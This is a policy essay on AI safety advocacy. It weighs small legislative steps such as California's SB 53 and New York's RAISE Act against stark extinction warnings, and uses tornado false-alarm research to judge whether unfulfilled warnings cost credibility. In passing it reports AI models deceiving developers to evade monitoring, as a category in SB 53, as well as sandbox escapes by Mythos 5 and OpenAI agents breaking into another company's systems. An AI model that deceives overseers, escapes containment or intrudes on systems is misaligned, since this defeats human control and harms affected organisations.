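Weick's evidence is a collection of successes, including a football team that reliably beat weak opponents and librarians who stopped cataloguing books on gay liberation under "abnormal sex relations". He did not count the small wins that led nowhere. He conceded that nobody can plot a series of small wins towards a major change, because each win alters the conditions for the next. The most one can hope for is that they move in the same general direction, so an advocate who thinks the world needs a treaty within five years cannot rely on them to produce one in time. He also conceded that minor changes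 can run out, citing a study of DuPont rayon factories where they produced most of the cost savings but were nearly exhausted 10 to 15 years after the last major change.

### Steps that lead on and steps that close the matter

A small step such as a reporting law makes further action easier if it leaves behind trained staff, definitions that courts have tested, and records of where the rules fall short. But it replaces further action if legislators decide they have dealt with AI and turn to other issues, or if the law itself bars stronger rules.

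One law can do some of both. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) states in its findings that "additional legislation may be needed" if smaller companies' models become dangerous. It also cancels any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risk. That is a sensible way to spare companies a patchwork of local rules, and little is lost when cities and counties can't make them. A national law that cancelled state rules in the same way would matter much more.

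Someone who wants a larger measure should ask, before backing a modest bill, whether passing it would leave them better placed to get the larger one. The Utah notes suggest checking whether the policy keeps future options open and whether it includes ways to measure success and fixed points for review.

### California's two attempts

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, was not an especially small request. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, build in a way to shut the model down, and assess its risks. From 2026 they would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and, according to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, publish the auditors' reports and give them to the attorney general. The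 bill's strictest provision would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, which broadly meant mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

The bill's backers justified it by pointing to familiar dangers. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists automated crime, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and chemical, nuclear and biological weapons. Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that people were already trying to cause such harms and that this was "not science fiction at all". One of the bill's three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had issued the extinction statement the year before. The sponsor's representative spoke of "catastrophic threats to society", and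 nobody quoted in the press release mentioned extinction.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to sorting models by their cost and computing power. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous and escape the rules, while a large one would face strict standards even for its most basic functions. The public might then feel a "false sense of security". He wanted regulation based on evidence about where AI was heading, and noted that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks". Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. A bill can do both by being too strict about some models and ignoring others, but the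 message gave Wiener little idea of what Newsom would sign.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting. Wiener returned with SB 53, which AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

California's SB 53 cannot block a model's release and does not require an outside audit. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The deadline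 for reporting incidents is 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general enforces it and can seek civil penalties, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

Under this law, a developer largely writes its own rules, and the state can hold it to them. A company with a weak framework can comply easily. But the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That gives a company's checkable claims about safety some legal weight, which they previously lacked.

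Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 applies almost as well to SB 53, the law he signed. SB 53 also selects models by computing power, and it adds a test of company size. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less computing power, so a model can be among the most capable and still fall below the threshold. His published reasons therefore cannot fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The change in duties explains it better, though other things had also changed.

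The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and its next deadline is 1 January 2027. By then, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the state's emergency services office must begin publishing annual, anonymised reports of incidents. A second department must begin yearly reviews of which models and developers count as "frontier", and those reviews could correct the threshold.

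### New York and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shrank before it became law. Like SB 1047, the version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its sponsors presented it as protection against bioweapons and automated crime. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating amendments that removed the prohibition, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and brought most of the rest into line with California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and added an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The duties begin on 1 January 2027.

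Federal politicians have tried to override such laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, little more than a week before Hochul signed, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so both laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. A national law of the kind senators discussed in September 2026 could override them or build on them.

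The Trump administration's measure looked smaller than either state's. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The government went much further on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice.

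| Measure | Main duty | Could it stop a release? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Assess, safeguard and audit the costliest models | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | No | In effect since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | Write a safety plan and report incidents | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable | Superseded by amendments |
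| RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | No | Duties begin 1 January 2027 |
| Federal executive order, June 2026 | None, as early access is voluntary | No | Officials are withholding details |
| Federal export-control action, June 2026 | Withdraw two models | Yes, and it did | Models restored after 19 days |

The export-control action went far beyond what the backers of SB 53 had sought, and beyond SB 1047 too, because it removed models that a company had already released. It meets some of the conditions for a small step, since one department acted at once under a power it already had. But the burden on Anthropic was large, and outsiders cannot tell what rule the company had broken or how another company could avoid the same treatment. The voluntary framework is no clearer. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release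 Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not explain how it works.

Advocates of large demands can point out that a government hostile to AI regulation took two leading models off the market in a day, without years of small wins beforehand. Advocates of small steps can reply that the action lasted 19 days and left no public rule behind. If the aim is lasting protection, advocates of small steps have the stronger argument, but they should still be uncomfortable that they never asked for the only measure here that took a model off the market.

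### What two bills and a governor can't settle

Too much else changed in California between 2024 and 2025 to treat the failure of SB 1047 and the success of the smaller SB 53 as a test of whether small requests do better. The California Legislature lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the sponsors of SB 53. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, but the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Anthropic, whose support for SB 1047 had been lukewarm, endorsed SB 53. Newsom now had a report from his own experts to cite. A new federal administration had also taken office. In his veto message, Newsom had cited federal work on AI safety as a source of evidence-based guidance and had written that California might need to act alone if Congress did not. By September 2025, Biden's order was no longer in effect and Congress had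 passed nothing comparable.

The failure of SB 1047, a larger request, may also have helped its smaller successor pass. After a year of argument over a bill that could block releases, one that required reports looked mild, and companies had already had to say publicly which protections they could accept.

New York is a slightly better test, because the sponsors, the governor and the year stayed the same while the request shrank. But nobody knows whether Hochul would have vetoed the original. By then she also had California's new law as a model, and Trump's order gave states a reason to keep their rules alike. Together, the two cases make it more likely that dropping the power to block releases helped these laws pass, but they don't show how much.

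### Do small requests undercut large claims?

Nate Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks the drafters of SB 1047 drew the wrong lesson from its defeat. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, wrote that he had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and about the need for rules with teeth. His objection to modest bills can be set out in steps:

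1. People expect a request to be in proportion to the fear behind it.
2. Someone who believed that AI was going to kill everyone would not respond by asking for annual reports.
3. A politician who sees a bill that asks for annual reports will therefore conclude that its backers don't believe in the danger, or suspect that they are up to something.
4. That politician will treat the bill as ordinary regulation of a young industry, and worry about competition with China and the burden on new companies.
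5. So the bill does nothing to convey the real danger, and may make its backers less believable when they try to.

As evidence for the fourth step, Soares quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would set America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Both men were talking about AI as an industry. But someone worried about losing to China would object even more to a halt than to a report, so the quotations don't show that a blunter bill would have done better. Soares admits that the episode proves little. A friend who helped write SB 1047 thought it had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if its drafters had watered it down a little more, and Soares says he and his friend had each fitted the same events to what they already believed.

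Soares also undersells SB 1047 by describing it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, when it would have made some releases illegal. His description much better fits SB 53, which became law three months after he wrote. If modest requests put politicians off by seeming "fishy", SB 53 should have put them off more, because it was weaker. The evidence since then favours his friend's view of what can pass, subject to the reservations about timing and sponsors. But Soares may well be right that the laws that pass won't do much about extinction. Under both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a company could still build a superintelligence if it published a framework first.

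The second step is the weakest. People who are terrified of fire still buy smoke alarms, and nobody concludes from this that they aren't worried about fire. A small request looks suspicious when the person making it won't say what they are afraid of. *A Right to Warn* combined a fear of extinction with modest requests, and the two are reasonably consistent. Soares says in a footnote that his idea of courage allows someone to tell a senator what they believe and then cooperate "in areas where our interests overlap". He objects to people using a small request to hide a large fear, and his wider case for candour does not depend on the size of the request.

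Supporters of reporting laws have a more direct answer, which is that reports produce the evidence for later and larger steps. California's legislators gave this as a reason for SB 53, writing that timely reports would let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. How much evidence they get depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, and it is narrow. The law lists four kinds:

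- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that demonstrably and materially increases catastrophic risk.

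Only the last category can apply before anyone gets hurt. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet used them, the theft would not trigger a report under the first category. The individual reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will mostly see an anonymized annual summary. If the first summary lists no incidents, that could mean nothing went wrong, nothing met the high threshold for reporting, or developers failed to report what did. Legislators could fix much of this by adding near misses to the list, another small step that would make the existing one far more useful.

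Enacted duties also outlast public attention. The pause letter dominated the news for a few weeks in 2023, and no laboratory paused. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers an incident in 2029 will still have 15 days to report it, whether or not the press is covering AI that month. This is an advantage, although bad definitions in a law last too. It is also worth less to people who expect superintelligence soon. If the reports arrive on schedule, California will have published four of them by the end of 2030. Someone who expects superintelligence before then has very few chances to learn from one report and change the law before the next.

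### Modest proposals with nobody to promote them

Small requests also fail because nobody makes them. In 2025 some advocates in Washington complained that American AI governance had about three researchers for every person trying to get a policy adopted. They argued that this had created a backlog of "orphaned" policies that specialists liked but nobody had turned into a usable document or taken to an official who could act on them.

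Some of these were very small. Researchers proposed in 2020 that AI companies promise to share any enormous future profits with the rest of humanity, but five years later nobody had drafted the clause for a company's charter. Others suggested in 2021 that the government promise not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for meeting to agree on minimum safety standards. This needed little more than a letter for one official to sign, but nobody had written it. Such a letter might protect an agreement like the state lawmakers' 2026 pact. A proposal to make developers carry insurance stalled because its supporters had not even worked out how much to require.

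Writing a policy document forces people to answer questions they could avoid in a research paper. When advocates took a model bill to Congress, staff kept asking which department would run the new office it proposed. The advocates had considered the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but its employees told them that the agency does not regulate companies and did not want to start, which they would not have learned from the academic literature.

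A healthy field should have more ideas than it promotes, since some will turn out to be impractical or harmful. But drafting is one of the main ways to find out which, and a proposal that nobody has drafted hasn't failed any test. Transparency rules, by contrast, already had supporters. Members of Congress had introduced several bills on the subject, and in California three organisations sponsored SB 53, two of which had recently been involved in the fight over SB 1047. SB 53 may have passed as much because advocates persisted in Sacramento for two years as because their request was modest.

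## Whether unfulfilled warnings cost the people who give them

People who ask for small steps have to go back to the same officials year after year, so they need those officials to go on believing them. Many worry that broad warnings will use up that belief. A *false alarm* is a warning after which the event does not occur, whether or not the warning was justified at the time. The argument against risking one takes its name from Aesop's shepherd boy, who cried "wolf" so often that the villagers stayed at home when a wolf finally came. It has four premises:

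1. People judge a warning by whether the event happens.
2. They take a quiet period as a sign that the warning was wrong.
3. They then give less weight to the next warning.
4. They do this even when the next warning deserves belief.

If all four are true, an advocate who says in 2026 that AI may kill everyone makes it harder for anyone to raise the alarm in 2036, when the danger may be greater.

### The shepherd boy's arithmetic

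The usual moral of the fable is that nobody believes a liar. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, suggested that this may be too hard on the boy. They borrowed a rule from weather forecasting, under which a warning is worth giving if

p > C/L

where p is the probability of harm, C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss that the precaution would prevent. In their example, six villagers leave work for an hour at $10 each, so C is $60. A wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, so L is $600. C/L is therefore 0.1, and the boy should call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent.

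Now suppose that three villagers are enough to scare off a wolf, which halves the cost of answering a call to $30. If the boy calls 100 times, each time with a 10 percent chance of a wolf, the villagers lose $3,000 in wages and can expect to prevent ten attacks, which saves them $6,000. Their expected net gain is $3,000, even though about nine in ten calls are false alarms.

He will probably also look foolish from the start. The villagers in Aesop's fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms, and the chance that his first three calls are all false alarms is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent.

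### When it pays to hold back

The rule assumes that everyone responds to every warning. Suppose instead that after each false alarm, some villagers ignore the next call. The boy sees a faint sign today, indicating a 12 percent chance of a wolf, and expects a much clearer sign next month, indicating a 50 percent chance. With the original six villagers, calling today is worth 0.12 × $600 − $60 = $12 to the village. Calling next month is worth 0.50 × $600 − $60 = $240 if everyone comes, and proportionately less if some stay at home.

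Today's call has an 88 percent chance of being a false alarm. If a false alarm would keep 10 percent of the villagers at home next month, calling today has an expected cost of 0.88 × 0.10 × $240, or about $21. That is more than the $12 benefit, so the boy should keep quiet. If it would keep only 5 percent at home, the expected cost is about $11 and he should call.

When the precaution is very cheap compared with the loss, the condition for holding back becomes

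p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁) < d × p₂

where p₁ is the probability today, p₂ is the probability when the clearer sign arrives, and d is the share of the audience that a false alarm would drive away. The loss, L, has dropped out. The stakes therefore can't settle whether to speak now, because a bigger catastrophe makes the early warning and the later one more valuable by the same factor. Someone who puts the danger at 10 percent today and expects to put it at 50 percent later should wait only if a false alarm would cost them more than 22 percent of their audience.

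Waiting also makes sense only if a clearer sign will come early enough to act on. People who expect a dangerous AI to behave well until it is sure of winning don't expect such a sign, so they see no reason to save their credibility for a later warning.

Roulston and Smith worked out the same trade-off for a forecaster who issues a long series of warnings. They assumed, for simplicity, that the share of people who respond equals the lowest probability at which the forecaster will warn. If the boy calls whenever the chance of a wolf is at least 10 percent, a tenth of the village comes, and if he calls only when he is certain, everyone does. If every probability from 0 to 100 percent comes up equally often, the village does best when the boy waits until the chance of a wolf is about 59 percent.

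| When the boy calls | Share who respond | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | $300 |
| Above 10% | Everyone | $57 |
| Above 10% | 10% | $276 |
| Above 59% | 59% | $199 |

Britain's Met Office used a 60 percent threshold for its early warnings of severe weather at the time, and Roulston and Smith thought that imperfect compliance might justify it. But their result depends on a frequent hazard and an audience with very little tolerance for false alarms. When confident forecasts were rare and the audience would respond only to near certainty, raising the threshold cut costs by less than 5 percent, because the forecaster rarely had a confident warning to give. Warnings about human extinction are closer to that case.

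They also described a solution, which is to state the probability. A forecaster who only says "warning" or "no warning" has to guess how burdensome the precaution is for each listener and how many false alarms each will tolerate. Stating the probability leaves those judgements to the listener, so the forecaster has no reason to overstate or understate the risk.

### Do people keep count?

Most of what researchers know about false alarms outside the laboratory comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), asked people in areas with recent warnings to define a false alarm in their own words. More than 80 percent described a predicted event that did not happen. Over three-quarters of those people also commented, unprompted, on blame. Some thought a false alarm meant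 the forecasters had no good reason to issue the warning, while others thought the forecasters were right to issue it even though no tornado came. Another 2 percent or so denied that false alarms exist.

People notice whether the event happened, but many also ask whether the warning was reasonable, which is easier to judge if somebody explains what went wrong. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a University College London briefing, advises that a single false alarm will usually not reduce the response to a later warning if the public understands why it happened. Repeated false alarms are more of a problem.

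People are also bad at judging how often warnings prove false. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States. On average, respondents thought that 39 percent of tornado warnings in their area were false alarms, but the true figure for their counties averaged about 87 percent. Roughly three in ten lived in counties where no warning in the previous five years had come with a confirmed tornado. When no tornado came, respondents mostly felt relieved and grateful, and they were no angrier than during the warning.

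This counts against the idea that people automatically take a quiet period as a sign that the warning was wrong. AI warnings may fare worse, however, because they have opponents. Nobody makes money by reminding people in Alabama of forecast tornadoes that never came, but many people would like AI advocates to look foolish and will keep a public count of their unfulfilled warnings.

### Do they stop responding?

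The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the effects of false alarms in a laboratory and published the results in a 1984 book on crying wolf. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, gave them three stages of warning over three minutes, and let them protect themselves at any point before the shock. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first stage began. He reported relatively strong and reliable effects from false alarms, then tried to separate the effect on fear from the effect on behaviour. The distinction matters because someone who is no longer frightened may still take cover.

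The most worrying result from outside the laboratory comes from a study of tornado warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Other things being equal, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. However, deaths are an indirect measure of whether people took shelter, and areas with higher false-alarm ratios may differ in ways the comparison missed.

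Trainor and colleagues measured behaviour more directly by asking people what they had done within a month of a warning. For every ten-point rise in a county's false-alarm ratio, the odds that a resident took any protective action fell by about 18 percent. But residents' own impressions of how often false alarms happened did not predict what they did. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who don't notice them, and Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result.

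*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought the warning system made many errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical storm. Their impressions of the system partly reflected the warnings they had actually received. An earlier conference version (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2013) used an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. Answers about a hypothetical storm are weaker evidence than behavior in a real one.

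Lim and colleagues found no such effect. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents reported taking action, and neither did the number of warnings. Residents who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who often take shelter are more likely to remember false alarms. But nearly everyone surveyed lived with very inaccurate warnings, so there were few people with accurate warnings for comparison. The study is good evidence that people will tolerate many false alarms, but weaker evidence that false alarms do no harm.

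*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment that varied the number of false alarms directly. Participants decided each night, with advice from a computer, whether to salt a town's roads, and faced a large penalty if they withheld salt and the roads froze. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, one group got 45 recommendations to salt, of which 29 were false alarms, and another got 56, of which 38 were. The second group trusted the forecasts less and followed the advice less often, though the effect was moderate. Cutting false alarms slightly below the normal rate made no significant difference, and cutting them substantially led to worse decisions.

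Telling participants the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) likewise found that flat recommendations to act are more prone to the cry-wolf effect than stated probabilities are. That supports Roulston and Smith's advice, at least for audiences who make the same decision many times and see how it turns out. People who hear a probability only once may ignore it. In the short story *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers run out, find no wolf, and conclude that the boy's probabilities are wrong.

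Together, these studies suggest that frequent false alarms probably modestly reduce the response to later warnings. None found an audience that had stopped listening, as the villagers do in Aesop's "The Boy Who Cried Wolf."

### From tornadoes to AI

People soon learn whether a tornado warning was right, and there are many such warnings. The counties where Lim and colleagues' respondents lived averaged about 12 or 13 in five years. Some of those warnings come true, which gives people a reason to keep listening. Extinction warnings take decades to resolve, and a speaker who gives only that kind can never be proved right, because nobody would survive to confirm it.

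The precautions also differ in scale. Sheltering from a tornado takes up part of a family's evening. Halting AI development would cost companies and governments enormous sums, so C/L would be higher. People who have paid that much will want to know whether the precaution was needed. A reporting law is a much smaller burden, closer to that of sheltering, so a false alarm that leads only to a reporting law should cause less resentment.

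The tornado research is a better guide to the smaller warnings that accompany each new AI model, because these recur and turn out right or wrong within a year or two. Even there, the National Weather Service has the advantage of being a single agency with a single track record. AI warnings come from rival companies, academics, protesters and people on social media, and a listener who is annoyed with one of them may discount them all.

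People who warn about AI can be attacked over predictions that others made. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written in October for the campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) attacked Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic over fears that AI would wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and had given a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within about ten years. Hubinger's forecast was weeks old, and no one can call it a false alarm before 2036. As evidence of a bad record, Jones mostly cited other people's projects and predictions, including Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse and Elon Musk's prediction of a man on Mars.

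Jones nevertheless calls the threat from rogue AI "very real", citing bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, and complains that other people's wild predictions distract from it and make it harder to explain. This is an example of the fourth premise, and it also shows that a warning can cause problems for people who never gave it.

Someone who forecasts a catastrophe that doesn't happen should lose a little credibility. The likelihood calculation put the loss at only about two percentage points for a 10 percent forecast followed by a quiet decade. The crying wolf argument holds only if people discount speakers by much more than that, or discount the wrong speakers, as Jones did.

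### GPT-2 and the search for failed prophecies

Critics most often cite GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for misinformation and similar abuses. It released larger versions in stages while it studied the problem, and released the full model that November. No flood of fake news followed. People still bring up the episode as a time when OpenAI thought a rather feeble text generator was too dangerous to release.

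The decision is easy to defend under the p > C/L rule. It made outside researchers wait about nine months for one model, so even a small chance of serious misuse could justify it. OpenAI also gave a narrow warning, not a prediction of catastrophe, and took a small, temporary precaution, much as advocates of small steps would recommend. Critics still remember the warning as a failed prophecy of doom, which suggests that modest warnings can also become false alarms.

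Kevin Roose, who had reported on the 2023 extinction statement, told a panel in December 2024 that people were discounting predictions of AI catastrophe because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Around the same time, an AI safety advocate publicly asked for examples of a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and nobody supplied one. This was not a thorough search, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the advocate's followers were probably sympathetic, but critics with a good example would have had a strong reason to share it.

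The replies included some demands that look worse in hindsight. In 2023, The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed that developers of models trained with between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations commit to withdrawing any they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had probably already released a model above the lower limit for anyone to download. Few listeners will distinguish between asking for a rule and predicting disaster without it, particularly when the rule would have taken a product they now use off the market.

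Failed predictions are scarce partly because few broad warnings come with a date. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects the catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so its absence can't prove him wrong before 2043. The advocate who went looking for failures conceded that the charge of crying wolf would be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity had appeared within ten years.

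### Looking foolish by 2033

Some people who feared extinction from AI had predicted this. In mid-2023, as senior scientists and politicians were taking up the subject, a post on a forum used by AI safety researchers argued that the campaign might have succeeded too early. Its author thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 the public would have had many benefits from AI and some ordinary harms, and the extinction warnings of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had staked their reputations on those warnings would be embarrassed, and nobody would want to hear about the risk again just as the most dangerous period began.

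The best reply was that even if the real danger was 20 or 30 years off, people in 2033 would see AI doing impressive things and plainly becoming more powerful, so few would think the warnings had been absurd. Another participant doubted this, arguing that if impressive systems helped people and did no large-scale harm, the public would grow fonder of AI and somebody would accuse the "doomers" of delaying something wonderful.

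By December 2026 the first half of the reply had come true, well ahead of schedule. AI had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and OpenAI's agents had reportedly broken into another company's systems. Critics can no longer say that the advocates of 2023 feared a weak technology. But Jones's article shows that the accusation survives, because advances in capability confirm that AI is becoming powerful without confirming that it will kill anyone.

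Officials have not stopped listening either, as the state laws passed since 2023 show. This is weak evidence about how they would receive a second extinction warning, because the laws' backers mostly talked about cyberattacks and weapons. But it counts against the fear that the first warning would discredit the whole subject within a few years.

### Trains, electricity and other ends of the world

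Some critics also fault AI advocates for mistaken warnings that earlier generations gave about other technologies. On the same panel as Roose, the investor Sarah Guo said she was not worried about extinction because people had feared every new technology, and that "everything from trains to electricity" had once seemed like the end of the world.

The advocate who asked for failed predictions also checked this claim and found considerable fear of trains and electricity, but apparently nobody had argued that either would kill everyone. Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains might injure the brain and cause violent insanity, and by-laws confined "insane persons" to a separate carriage. Electricity frightened New Yorkers after overhead wires killed several people, including a lineman, John Feeks, whose body hung smouldering above the street. Thomas Edison added to the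 fear by having animals electrocuted in public to discredit a rival's alternating current.

Some people expected the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, to destroy the Earth. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, claiming that it might create a black hole. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that the collider was safe, but some of the leading scientists in AI are themselves warning about its dangers.

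This was an informal check by someone who had taken a side in the argument, and it looked only at technologies. Experts have predicted catastrophes that did not happen. In 1968, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Expertise alone therefore doesn't make a prediction reliable, and Ehrlich's forecast would have supported Guo's argument better than the example of trains.

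Even a long list of failed predictions of human extinction would prove less than it seems to. People can only look back on the ones that failed, because nobody would be left if one had come true.

### When the precaution works

A warning can also go unfulfilled because people acted on it. Many twentieth-century computers stored years as two digits, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900. Programmers spent more than a decade repairing them, and governments spent billions. The United Nations backed a centre to track each country's progress, and Russia and the United States worked together to prevent a glitch in their early-warning systems from starting a nuclear war. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the "Y2K bug" had been a panic about nothing.

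People would expect a quiet New Year's Day if the danger had been imaginary, but also if it had been real and the repairs had worked. Under the crying wolf argument, both cases count as false alarms. An advocate whose warning leads to effective safety rules will face the same problem, because the rules will look less necessary the better they work.

One way to tell whether a warning was mistaken or prevented the harm is to look at places that did less in response. Critics of the Y2K spending point out that some countries, such as Italy, prepared much later and also had few failures. Defenders reply that those countries were running software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. Some of the spending was probably unnecessary, but the comparison doesn't show that the original fault was harmless.

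Better evidence about the Y2K warning came before the deadline. The warning was unusually easy to check because a programmer could set a computer's clock forward to 2000, watch the program fail, repair it and run the test again. By late 1999, these tests had given governments good reason to expect the repairs to hold. The public learned this more slowly than it had learned of the warning, which made the calm New Year look more embarrassing than it was.

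AI developers can keep a similar record if they publish what a model did both before and after they corrected it. Anthropic partly did this by publishing sandbox figures that include the rate for Mythos 5 and the much lower rate for Mythos 5.2. If later models never escape and do no harm, the earlier figure will be evidence that there was something to fix. But no one can test an AI now as it will be when it becomes capable of taking over, so the danger that the extinction warnings describe can't be checked in the same way.

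## The case for stating the worst risk openly

Audiences forgive most false alarms, so a broad warning may cost its speaker fairly little. An advocate still needs a reason to give one. People who favour stating the worst risk openly have four:

- *Candour.* People who believe that AI may kill everyone owe the public that belief, and listeners take it more seriously when they hear it plainly.
- *Agenda.* Legislators won't pass a measure large enough to matter until they believe in the danger, so warnings have to come before bills.
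- *Window.* An extreme demand makes moderate ones look reasonable.
- *Time.* If the danger is a few years away, gradual steps will arrive too late.

The window argument is in tension with candour. An extreme demand might make a moderate one look good even if the person making it was bluffing, but an honest advocate asks for what they think is needed.

### Speaking without embarrassment

The case for candour is partly moral. If an advocate privately fears extinction but talks to an official about deepfakes instead, the official can't weigh or dispute the advocate's real reason for concern. This argument holds whether or not stating the fear openly persuades anybody.

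In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that stating the worst risk openly does persuade people. He says listeners pick up on social cues, so advocates who sound ashamed of their belief teach people to find it shameful. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, possibly starting within three years.

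He also cites the response to his book as evidence. He and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public.

Five out of seven is a striking result for a book with that title. But Soares chose whom to ask, and they had a whole book of argument to consider. One critic also replied that the dinner is evidence about which beliefs officials will accept, but provides little evidence about how to voice them.

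People who are less alarmed than Soares should be candid too. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent should say 25 percent, and may not be able to call honestly for a halt, because they think some ways of halting would leave the world worse off. One such researcher compared the call to stop AI to the demand of Iranian leftists that the Shah had to go, saying the leftists had a point about the Shah but did not get the revolution they wanted.

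### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Many listeners distrust arguments that they should act on a remote possibility because the stakes are huge. They hear such arguments often, usually from people selling something. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can always name a reward so large that its expected value exceeds what is in the wallet. Arguments about extinction can use the same trick, since even a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing eight billion people works out at 80,000 expected deaths.

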